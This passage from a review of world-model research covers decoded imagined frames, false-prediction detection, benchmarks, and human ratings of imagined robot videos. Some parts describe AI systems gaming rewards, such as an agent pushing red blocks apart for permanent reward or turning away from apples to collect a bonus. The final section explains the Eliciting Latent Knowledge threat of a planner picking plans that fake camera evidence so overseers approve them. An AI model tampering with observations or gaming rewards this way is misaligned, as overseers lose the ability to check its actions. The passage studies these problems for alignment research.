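*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property, but selectivity cannot show that the system uses the property. In the example of the ball stored twice, a linear probe on the number that the policy ignores would be both accurate and selective.

### What a camera image leaves out

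Some things that determine an agent's actions have no visible form, including MuZero's values and action probabilities and the cost that LeWorldModel's planner assigns to each plan. The agent's goal is usually missing from the images too. LeWorldModel's predictor doesn't take the goal as input, so two robots with the same model and opposite goals would produce identical imagined frames for the same actions.

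A decoded image does not show hidden variables, even if the model represents them perfectly. A light box and a heavy one can look the same, so two latent states that differ only in the box's weight should produce the same image, even though the robot needs to grip the boxes differently. A single frame also cannot show how fast something is moving or what the agent remembers about a closed drawer.

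Other displays can fill some of these gaps. Guei and colleagues printed the value and the policy next to each decoded Gomoku board, and so noticed that the values stayed reliable after the boards had blurred. A probe can read a speed or a weight, and a planner can list the cost of each plan below its final frame.

### Latent plans in words

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, turn the latent states into sentences. Their system, Somniloquy, adds a translation network to the third version of Dreamer. During training, a program uses fixed rules and the simulator's true state to describe each short sequence of events, and the network learns to produce the same description from the latent states. By default, the translation loss also trains the world model, but preventing this made little difference to translation quality.

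The test compared the system's description of a 16-step plan, given before acting, with the program's account of what happened when the plan was carried out. Scores were in BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share and equals 1 for identical texts. In Crafter, with a fixed map for each training run, the scores were consistently high. In AI2THOR, a realistic kitchen simulation, they were lower and more variable.

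A description can get a high BLEU-4 score despite a serious mistake. A 30-word description with one wrong word in the middle still scores about 0.91, even if that word is "upright" where it should be "tipped".

Barker and Leonetti tested random events in a grid world where teleporters send the agent to one of several places. They translated 30 imagined plans from each starting point and counted how often each destination appeared. The frequencies matched the true odds only "somewhat accurately".

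The translations can also influence behaviour directly, by supplying the reward from which a policy learns. In another grid world, Barker and Leonetti trained policies entirely in imagined rollouts and gave a reward as soon as the translation contained a requested goal, such as going to the red key. For all four goals they tested, the policy succeeded every time in the real environment after 100 updates.

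Somniloquy can describe only what the rule-based program describes, and the translator may fill in a stock phrase where the latent state contains nothing, just as a decoder fills in a usual colour. Barker and Leonetti also acknowledge that when a description is wrong, they cannot tell whether the translator or the world model caused the error. A counterpart of the three-row comparison would help, with the translator also describing the encodings of the real observations. Those encodings involve no multi-step prediction, so if their description is right and the plan's is wrong, the fault probably lies in the rollout.

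## Imagined futures that look right but are false

A robot can act on exactly what its imagined frames show and still fail, because the prediction itself may be wrong. Suppose a robot is about to close its gripper slightly to one side of a banana. An imagined frame is faithful if it shows what the predicted latent state contains, and true if it shows what will really happen. Here the gripper will close on nothing, which leaves four possibilities:

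| The latent state predicts | The imagined frame shows | Faithful to the model | True of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss | A miss | Yes | Yes |
| A held banana | A held banana | Yes | No |
| A miss | A held banana | No | No |
| A held banana | A miss | No | Yes |

An image that accurately shows a false prediction helps engineers find faults in the model. If the latent state and the frame both contain a held banana after a badly aimed grasp, an engineer learns that the model predicts success for such grasps and can retrain it on recordings of missed ones. The same frame misleads anyone who takes its realism as evidence that the grasp will work. A held banana and a missed one look equally ordinary, so a sharper picture is not evidence for either outcome.

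### A definition based on what the environment allows

*MEND* defines a false prediction by the states that the environment can reach. Let R(zₜ, aₜ) be the set of next states that are possible after action aₜ, and R(zₜ) the larger set of states possible after any action. A prediction ẑₜ₊₁ is false if it lies outside R(zₜ, aₜ), which can happen in two ways:

- **Unreachable state:** ẑₜ₊₁ is outside R(zₜ), so no action could lead there. For example, the agent passes through a wall.
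- **Wrong outcome for the action:** ẑₜ₊₁ is inside R(zₜ) but outside R(zₜ, aₜ). For example, the agent moves left after a command to move right.

Under this definition, a prediction can differ from what happened without being false. If a ball can go left or right at a fork, a predicted left turn is not false just because the ball went right.

Nobody can list all the reachable states, so MEND learns about them from recordings:

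1. Take two consecutive latent states, zₜ and zₜ₊₁, and add random noise σε to the second.
2. Train a network s, which receives zₜ and the noisy state, to output −ε/σ. This is the displacement back to the real state, −σε, divided by σ².
3. Apply the trained network to a prediction and compute ‖s(ẑₜ₊₁ | zₜ)‖². A large value suggests that the prediction is far from any state that could follow zₜ.

In tests on DINO-WM, MEND separated predictions with large errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.801 on Wall and 0.691 on PointMaze, two navigation environments. A simpler detector that fits one Gaussian distribution to valid states scored 0.648 and 0.631.

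These results do not quite test the definition. Both environments are deterministic, so R(zₜ, aₜ) contains a single state and, strictly, any error makes a prediction false. The researchers instead labelled only the half of the predictions with the larger errors as false. The scores therefore measure how well MEND finds larger-than-usual errors, which need not break any rule of the environment.

MEND's main detector ignores the action because it is designed to detect only unreachable states. A separate detector that checked whether the prediction fitted the action scored 0.490, no better than guessing. The paper explains that the world model receives the action as input, so even its false predictions are usually consistent with that action. An imagined agent that obeys its commands is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

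The network's output has a separate part for each image patch, so it can also mark where the error is. It located errors better on PointMaze than on Wall, although it was worse at detecting them on PointMaze. The paper also uses the output to correct predictions, but one correction step lowered the latent error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. The detector does not register an error when a prediction has moved to another reachable state, so the method cannot correct it. The false picture of a held banana may be an error of this kind, because a better-aimed grasp could have led to that state.

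### Predicted and real outcomes in WorldOracle

A recording of the same actions can expose such an error. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven world models the first frame of a real recording and the full list of recorded actions, then compared the generated video with what had happened. The models were IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, Cosmos 3 Nano, GE-Sim 2.0, JointControlVideo and OSCAR. They all output video, so a wrong outcome in the video is a wrong prediction.

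The test set has 335 episodes of picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In 275 of them, people controlled an AgiBot G2 or YAM robot, or did the task with their own hands. These episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts. About 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always predicted success would not do well on them. In the other 60 episodes, a trained policy controlled the AgiBot G2.

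In one of the paper's examples, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model's video shows the gripper picking it up. The video is convincing by itself, so a viewer can spot the error only by comparing the video with the recording beside it.

Duan and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 100:

- **Physical state correctness:** GPT-5.5 describes the real result of each attempt in short statements, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks how many of them hold in the generated frame.
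- **Interaction spatial alignment:** A vision network matches points on the real arm and objects to points in the generated frame. A typical distance of up to 30 pixels earns full marks and one of 150 pixels or more earns none, with deductions for uncertain matches.
- **Key interaction area fidelity:** This compares the appearance of the arm and objects in the two videos and ignores the background, which could otherwise dominate the score.
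- **Multi-view action coherence:** This measures the arm's alignment in three camera views. It applies only to models that generate all three.

The table gives the results for human-operated episodes on the AgiBot G2. In each cell, the left-hand figure covers the first 30 seconds and the right-hand figure covers the whole episode.

| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
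| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 67.6 → 56.2 |
| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 38.0 → 25.5 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 44.4 → 25.2 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 41.4 → 21.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 40.5 → 23.5 |

The statements used for the physical state score can describe objects that the robot did not touch, so a video in which nothing happens could still earn points. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that the model predicted 60% of attempts correctly, and the low scores over whole episodes are more serious than they look.

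All five models got worse over long episodes, but at different rates. Averaged over the three measures, Cosmos 3 ranked second for the first 60 seconds, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds. A short demonstration is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy over two minutes.

GE-Sim 2.0 did best by a wide margin. It receives the arm's planned path as a drawing aligned with the camera image, which may help. It had also trained on the AgiBot G1, which is similar to the G2, and its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds was 19.9 points on the AgiBot G2 but 6.8 on the YAM. Even GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the arm much better than the results of the arm's movements. Over whole episodes on the AgiBot G2, it scored 97.0 for the arm's alignment across camera views but 60.3 for the physical state.

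The arm's motion follows closely from the actions the model receives, while the object's motion depends on contact, which the model has to predict. In the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm alignment and 29.1 for object alignment, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All the models scored lower for the object, on both robots and on human hands.

Part of this gap comes from the measure, which treats matches as less certain when an object is small and has few points to match. In one of the paper's checks, a real frame compared with itself scored only 69.9 for alignment, even though the arm received the maximum score. If the arm and object counted equally, a perfect prediction of that object would have scored about 40. The appearance measure gives a perfect copy the maximum score, but it also shows a gap. On videos of human hands, the best model scored 39.7 for the hand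 and 15.2 for the object.

A generated video can show the correct arm motion with the wrong outcome, or the reverse. In one video, the arm follows the real one well (80.8), but a green drawer that the real robot closed stays open, so the physical state score is 0. In another, the gripper holds the yellow towel as it should (100), but the arm and towel follow a path far from the real one (9.7). In the episodes that a policy controlled, IRASim scored slightly higher than GE-Sim 2.0 for physical state (62.2 against 57.0, a difference within the margin of error), although its alignment was much worse (51.6 against 78.7).

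When people compared two generated videos alongside the real recording, the measures matched their choices in 88% to 93% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 wrote and judged the statements about outcomes, so Duan and colleagues had people check the statements too. The results do not show which design is best, because the models differ in size, training data and prior exposure to each robot.

### Drift towards familiar states

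Errors are harder to notice when a rollout moves towards situations that were common in training. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in the kind of recurrent latent model that PlaNet and the Dreamer agents use.

In a simplified example, a robot's arm is jammed at a distance x = 3 from its usual position. The training data contain few jammed arms, so the predictor has learned that arms return to their usual position, with x̂ₜ₊₁ = 0.7 · x̂ₜ. Suppose also that the model's uncertainty equals the predicted distance.

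| Step | Real position | Predicted position | Error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 0.08 |

The error grows while the uncertainty falls. The images may also become cleaner, because the decoder was trained on many images of arms in their usual position and few of jammed arms.

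Berger and colleagues tested two versions of the recurrent model on four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot, with five training runs per task. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five small networks trained to predict the next latent state. For each trained model, they selected 10 starting states with low disagreement and 10 with high, then ran 10 rollouts of 50 steps from each state.

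To measure the error, they trained another decoder to read the robot's physical state, such as its joint angles, from the latent state. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

| Starting states | Error in body positions | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | Grows | Stays low |
| High disagreement | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to the level of the other group |

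In a control test, the model updated its latent state with a real image before each one-step prediction. The predictions then stayed accurate from familiar starting states and improved from unfamiliar ones. A faulty decoder is therefore unlikely to explain the growing error. The decoded images also stayed close to the simulator in the control test but moved away from it in imagined rollouts.

The five networks can agree because each one predicts only the next step from the current imagined state. If that state is an ordinary running pose, their predictions will be similar because they were trained on many similar examples, even if the real robot has fallen over. The uncertainty maps of Mei and colleagues have a related weakness, since they can lose uncertainty from earlier in a long video.

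Berger and colleagues also compared predicted and real rewards from 1,000 starting states per training run and found that the imagined rollouts systematically overestimated reward. They suggest that the familiar states often belong to successful behaviour. A policy trained on such rollouts may learn from successes that would not really happen, and a person watching the decoded frames could see a robot running well when the real one would stumble.

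The evidence for the drift itself is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional plots in which rollouts from unfamiliar states move onto paths that are common in the training runs. In the same kind of test, a model that predicts the robot's physical state directly became unstable instead, which makes its errors easier to notice. Berger and colleagues call the plots qualitative observations, not definitive findings. The growing error and falling disagreement do not depend on the plots, but they could have a cause other than drift.

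### One rollout, frame by frame

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use "knowledge boundary" for the limit of the region in which a world model's predictions are reliable. They illustrate it with a strip of real frames above imagined ones, with a reward under each frame. After three frames of context, the model predicts seven more without seeing the real ones. The layout suggests that the upper row of rewards belongs to the real frames:

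| Frame after the context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | 1.113 | 1.241 | 1.259 | 1.305 | 1.457 | 1.496 | 1.640 |
| Predicted reward | 1.237 | 1.053 | 0.982 | 0.522 | 0.694 | 0.408 | 0.341 |

The predicted reward is close to the real one in the first frame, but it is less than half the real reward by the fourth and about a fifth by the seventh. The real situation steadily improves while the imagined one mostly gets worse. This error is pessimistic, whereas Berger and colleagues found optimistic errors on average, so the direction evidently varies between rollouts or environments.

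Comparing the two rows requires knowing the real future. During training, Liu and colleagues therefore use the disagreement among five networks instead. They flag an imagined state at step t if its disagreement u satisfies

u > μₜ + 2σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the running average and standard deviation of disagreement at that step. If at least 25% of the states in a rollout are flagged, the policy does not learn from it. The same disagreement also serves as a bonus reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent with both additions earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for the third Dreamer. Each addition also helped by itself, so disagreement does identify some harmful rollouts.

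Liu and colleagues found that disagreement rose with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks, while Berger and colleagues found that it stayed low or fell. These results may both be right, because the networks in the two studies predict different things and Berger and colleagues chose extreme starting states. But a rise in average disagreement does not show that disagreement tracks the error in each rollout. The filter also compares each rollout with others at the same depth, so it would miss an error that they all share.

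### Image accuracy and task performance

A model that predicts images more accurately might still be better for control, even if individual rollouts can mislead. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* on seven simulated tasks with 64 by 64 pixel images. They trained two kinds of world model at several sizes, so that their accuracy varied, and used the same planning method with each. The table gives the correlation between image error and task score, where −1 is the strongest possible link between lower error and higher scores.

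| Task | Model that predicts in image space | Model that predicts in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | −0.96 | −0.92 |
| Cartpole Swingup | −0.94 | −0.74 |
| Cartpole Balance | −0.93 | −0.81 |
| Walker Walk | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| Reacher Easy | −0.36 | −0.88 |
| Finger Spin | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The paper concludes that image accuracy correlates strongly with performance, but this holds for both kinds of model in only three of the seven tasks. In Ball in Cup Catch, models of every size scored close to the maximum, so there was little variation to explain. In Finger Spin, the image-space model's scores did vary widely, but they did not follow its image error.

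Planning with the true simulator, whose predictions are perfect, did not always give the best score. An image-predicting model beat it on Cartpole Balance, for example. Babaeizadeh and colleagues point out that planning extends only a short way ahead, so even perfect predictions do not guarantee the best actions. Each model also collected its own training data, and the researchers suggest that a less accurate model may sometimes lead to more useful exploration. When all the models learned from the same data, those with more accurate reward predictions usually performed better, but these were often not the models that performed best when each collected its own data.

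*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) also finds a loose connection between further training and planning success in latent models. It reports that further training raised planning success in 9 of 13 configurations, and the clearest gain was only 3 percentage points.

In an extreme case, *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) removed the anti-collapse term from LeWorldModel's loss. On four tasks, the latent prediction error over five steps fell by more than four orders of magnitude, but planning success also fell, from 92% to 2% in the worst case. Most of the success rates come from only 50 episodes, but a difference that large is not chance. A complete collapse would be immediately obvious in the reconstructions, because the decoder could draw only the average image, whatever the real frame showed.

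Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) found a less obvious failure in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land softly on a pad. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, they trained a Dreamer-style model on 872 games played by people. The model's inputs are eight numbers, such as position and speed, instead of images, so lost objects and blurry decoders can't cause the failure. They saved the model 100 times during training and tested each version by having a planner use it to try to land the spacecraft in 20 games.

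In the main run, the average score, smoothed over neighbouring versions, peaked at 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after 380. The error on held-out recordings kept falling throughout. Five of eight runs with different random seeds collapsed. With the same seed and settings, a run collapsed when trained on one type of graphics card but not on another. In one comparison of five runs, the run with the highest error on held-out recordings late in training had by far the best landing scores.

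One possible reason is that recordings test the wrong states. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) assumes that the prediction error ε at a latent state z satisfies

‖ε‖ ≤ δ₀ + L · r(z)

where r(z) is the distance from z to the states in the training data, δ₀ is the limit on the error at those states, and L sets how fast this limit grows away from them. A test on similar recordings measures mostly δ₀. Further training can reduce it while the planner fails at states where r is large.

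Smolyanskiy and Shock checked nine runs and found that the planner's imagined states moved no further from the training data in the runs that collapsed than in the healthy runs. Their test ended before the spacecraft touched the ground, so it could not detect problems during the landing itself. They also found that the model hardly predicted crashes. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but when the model imagined one 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This happened in healthy runs too, so it does not explain the collapses by itself.

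Smolyanskiy and Shock also searched for a warning sign that needs only the model and the recordings. None of the 108 candidates passed a statistical test that allowed for the number tried, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. Earlier versions of their paper claimed that one such measure could predict collapse, but they have withdrawn that claim. They recommend testing the planner on a small number of real attempts instead.

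## People judging imagined videos

Real attempts are a reliable test of a planner, but some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. A person can instead rate videos of attempts imagined by the world model, and the system can learn from the ratings before it acts. This works only if the person can see what happens in the videos and the ratings remain useful in the real environment.

### ReQueST

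Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. It trains a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate a situation:

1. Train a world model on recordings, for example of an agent acting at random.
2. Search for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ · log p(τ). Here J measures how useful a rating of τ would be, p(τ) is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be.
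3. Show the decoded trajectory to a user, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train several reward models on all the labels so far, and repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. Let a planner choose actions with the highest predicted reward.

The search uses four versions of J, which respectively favour trajectories on which the reward models' predictions differ, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike earlier trajectories. High-reward trajectories help the user catch a reward model that has learned to reward the wrong thing. Low-reward trajectories supply examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

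In a navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. This result is not evidence about imagined videos, because the state was just a position, the researchers programmed the rule for movement instead of having a model learn it, and a program supplied the labels.

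The car-racing test did use a learned world model and images of 64 by 64 pixels, though the labels again came from a program. ReQueST outperformed methods that used labels only for real driving. But when the search could choose any latent states, the videos were incomprehensible, a problem similar to the diffuse subgoals in *Mind the Gap*. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each video from a real frame and allowed only transitions that the world model predicted.

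### Human ratings in a 3D environment

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent sees an arena in first person, at 96 by 72 pixels, and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, it can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary learning agent would receive.

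| Human task | Amount | People | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore safely, to train the world model | 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames | 20 | 160 hours |
| Rate imagined videos of random actions | 500 clips | 1 | 8 hours |
| Rate imagined videos with very high or very low predicted reward | 200 clips | 1 | 2 hours |

The raters drew a curve for each 50-frame clip that gave every frame a value between −1 and 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge or a red block. When the raters used simple labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

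In the version with the edge, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning agent. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls during ReQueST's training came from mistakes by the people recording the exploration. The finished agent ate two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for random movement. In the version with the blocks, only the ReQueST agents, with their learned reward model, could do the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and hardly did the task.

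### Ratings of blurred and vanishing apples

Rahtz and colleagues traced several failures to the imagined images. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. These faults kept raters from judging distances to the apples consistently, which harmed both the ratings and the agent's performance. More recordings improved the images, but some faults remained even with 100,000. The world model also placed red blocks in arbitrary positions if none were visible in the starting frame, so the researchers chose starting points where the agent could see them.

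Raters had instructions to draw 0 when a video became too blurry to follow, and to treat a partly visible apple as absent. This kept the ratings consistent, but 0 was also the rating for looking at a harmless wall. If blur hid a fall, the reward model would learn that the fall was harmless.

Trained on the curves alone, the agent would have learned to stand next to an apple, so the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. Eating an apple produces this pattern, but so would an apple that the world model makes disappear by mistake. Rahtz and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the agent collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

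The images were not good enough for people to check whether a finished agent was safe before it acted for real, which may be the most valuable use for them. In principle, a person could do this by watching the agent in imagined episodes. Rahtz and colleagues explain that the imagined world would have to stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real one, and that their world models did neither.

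### Comparing clips instead of labelling them

In the successors to *ReQueST*, people mostly compare two imagined clips. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used such comparisons, and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) added questions about safety. In the latter's method, DROPJ, a person first drives inside the decoded world with the arrow keys, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. In the basic car-racing game, ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough. The person then watches pairs of 20-frame clips from these drives, says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, chooses the better one.

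The answer becomes a target μ for the probability that the left clip is better. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the left and right clips, the reward model computes this probability as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When both clips are safe and the person prefers the left one, μ is 0.75, which the model matches when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. When only the left clip is safe, μ is 1, and training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart, so safety counts for more than speed.

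DROPJ needed 500 comparisons, which took a person about 66 minutes. ReQueST, which the researchers also ran with a human labeller, needed 3,675 labels and about 102 minutes, plus four hours of waiting while the computer searched for clips. In ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time off the road than a car trained on preferences alone. It also drove more cautiously and covered less of the track than the best preference-only version. A standard agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning, whereas DROPJ made all its training mistakes in imagined driving.

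A second person answered the same 600 pairs, which gives some idea of how often the videos were unusable. Both people skipped 172 pairs, and one of them skipped another 38, so 35% of the pairs lacked at least one answer. Reasons for skipping included visible hallucinations and driving that was hard to judge. When both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 pairs with an unsafe clip and on 22 of 97 pairs in which both clips were safe. This agreement shows that the two people interpreted the clips alike, but not that the clips were accurate, since the same convincing mistake would mislead both.

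When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately made some answers wrong, DROPJ still worked with errors in 60% of the pairs without an unsafe clip, but it failed once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

### How image errors affect the reward model

A rating can be correct even when the prediction is false. If an imagined car ends up on the grass when the real one would have stayed on the road, "unsafe" is still the right label for the imagined video. The reward model can learn from that label, although the same false prediction may later cause the planner to choose badly. This may be why DROPJ still drove fairly well when its world model was trained on only 25 recordings instead of 600 and could barely produce a bend in the road. DROPJ failed when the world model was trained on 10 recordings.

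Detail that the decoder invents can do more harm. In DROPJ and in Reddy and colleagues' car-racing test, the person rates the decoded image, but the reward model receives the latent state. If the decoder draws road where the latent state contains grass, the reward model learns to treat that grass as safe. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model receives the same decoded frame that the person rated. But their planner has to decode every future it considers, so an invented apple can attract the agent.

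### Correcting the world model with human judgements

People could also help repair the predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking them which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic, not which is better at the task. Suppose one rollout reaches a goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around it. Someone judging realism would reject the shortcut, but someone judging success may prefer it, which would reward the agent for exploiting the model's mistake.

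Their method uses the same formula for P, but replaces the total reward of each rollout with its log-probability under the world model, so training makes realistic transitions more probable. Learning a simple world from scratch took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. The method is far too inefficient for that purpose, but more practical for correcting a trained model. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons concentrated on uncertain transitions raised a trained model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%.

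Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people easily spot gross violations of physics, but a program with access to the true transitions made all the comparisons in their experiments. Even if people do easily spot violations involving walls, the missed grasp in *WorldOracle* is harder to spot, because an imagined robot holding a piece of fruit violates no law of physics.

### Images as explanations of an agent's failures

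In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a world model's images help people without AI expertise understand an agent. They added a reverse world model to the third version of Dreamer. Given a desired outcome and the action that would lead to it, this model predicts the situation that should have come before. Its decoded image shows what the surroundings would have needed to look like for the agent to choose that action.

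The 70 participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a game world with strange recipes that might require ingredients such as lava. The researchers had trained the agent on a single fixed layout and then moved, blocked or removed an object, so it failed or took a poor route. Every participant saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 participants also saw an image from the reverse model with each snapshot. All the participants had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

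| What had changed | Correct with images | Correct without images | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All four | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a correct answer with the images by the odds without them. The benefit was large and statistically significant in every scenario. Participants with the images also reported less mental effort and greater satisfaction, and they took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes against 3.68).

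These images show a past that the agent would have needed, rather than a forecast. The study therefore supports using a world model's images to explain a failure, but it does not test whether people understand a plan better after watching its imagined future. The agent's narrow training probably also helped, because the agent expected one familiar layout and the difference between that layout and the real scene explained the failure. An agent trained in many kitchens might have no single expected layout to show.

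### Trust without better judgement

Participants who saw the images also trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.034). Singh and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the agent had just performed badly in all four scenarios, so greater trust in it would be harder to defend than greater trust in the explanations. The questionnaire included an item about being wary of "the tool", which could mean either the agent or the explanations.

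*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports a randomised trial in which people estimated ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction and a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that influenced the prediction. Some of the maps were random, yet even these obviously faulty maps did not significantly lower people's trust in the model. The trial did not involve predicted videos, but it shows why trust is a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy.

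Suppose a study showed people imagined videos, half of them with a false outcome, and asked which ones to believe. Its results might look like this:

| Viewers | Believe true videos | Believe false videos | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Shown sharper images | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Shown where the model is unreliable | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In this example, sharper images make viewers more likely to believe what they see, whether or not it is accurate, so their trust rises but their judgement does not improve. Singh and colleagues' study could not detect such an effect because it had no condition with false or misleading images.

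### Can viewers detect a false future?

Few studies seem to test this directly. Most ask people which generated videos they prefer or how plausible they look:

- In *Peeled Depth as a Unified Action Interface for Dexterous World Models* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of generated videos of hands and objects, with the real video shown for reference.
- In *MIND-V* (2025), 30 volunteers with technical backgrounds chose among generated robot videos, judging whether each completed the task, looked physically plausible and was free of visual faults.
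- *RoboTrustBench* (2026) had three people rate each of 1,260 robot videos on 13 criteria. They saw the instruction, the starting image and the generated video, but no recording of a real outcome.

People deciding whether to let a robot act have no real video for reference, and without one, raters can judge only whether an outcome is plausible. *Dream.exe* (2026) comes closer to that decision by having four annotators rate what they expected to happen if a robot carried out the generated behaviour. The paper also measures actual success. Comparing the ratings with the measured results for each video would show how well people can predict failure.

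Testing an AI judge on both real and generated clips can separate the judge's mistakes from flaws in the generated videos. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 twelve frames from each clip and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The judge was right about 81.6% of 256 real clips. On versions generated by two world models, its verdicts matched the real outcome 64.5% and 66.4% of the time. The errors on real clips are the judge's own. The further drop of 15 to 17 percentage points comes from the generated videos, which may show the wrong outcome or show the right one unclearly. The same test with human viewers would directly measure what they can learn from an imagined future.

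### When the camera is deceived

Viewers could approve a disastrous plan even if they never misread an image. Rahtz and colleagues' raters could recognise tampering because the red blocks were in view, but the paper warns that future AI systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, develops this problem with the example of an AI system that controls a vault and has to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will record after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. If a plan led to a thief taking the diamond and feeding the camera a false picture of it, a perfect forecast of the recording would still show the diamond in its place.

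The decoder has invented nothing, and the camera will record exactly what the imagined frame shows. But to predict the recording, the model may have had to represent the theft and the false picture, and the decoded video leaves both out. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the report's summary, which says the model "knows" facts that would change people's evaluation if they learned them. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever looks best on camera.

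One response is to add sensors. A scale under the diamond could reveal a theft even if the camera image is faked, and each independent sensor makes deception harder. But people would then approve plans based on the predicted camera and scale readings, and a plan that fakes the image and leaves a stone of the same weight would pass both checks. Extra sensors help as long as fooling all of them is harder than protecting the diamond, but this is difficult to guarantee when the system can find plans people would not think of.

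Another reply is to train a network to answer questions directly from the model's latent state. But its answers may be either descriptions of what the latent state contains or predictions of what a person watching the video would say.

| Situation | Camera shows the diamond | Answer based on the latent state | Answer a viewer would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | It is there | It is there |
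| A thief visibly takes it | No | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Yes | It is gone | It is there |

If the training examples include only situations that people can judge correctly, both kinds of network get every answer right, so the training loss does not distinguish them. Including fakes that fooled the labellers would be worse, because the diamond would be labelled as present and training would penalise the truthful answer.

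Researchers therefore cannot tell from good answers on checkable questions whether a network reads the answer from the latent state or imitates the viewer. Reading the latent state might be simpler, in which case training might favour it. Much as Barker and Leonetti trained their translator on a simulator's true state, researchers can use a simulator to supply correct labels even when the picture is misleading. They could train the network on some kinds of deception and test it on others, but even if it succeeded, they would not know how it handles a deception that nobody thought to simulate.
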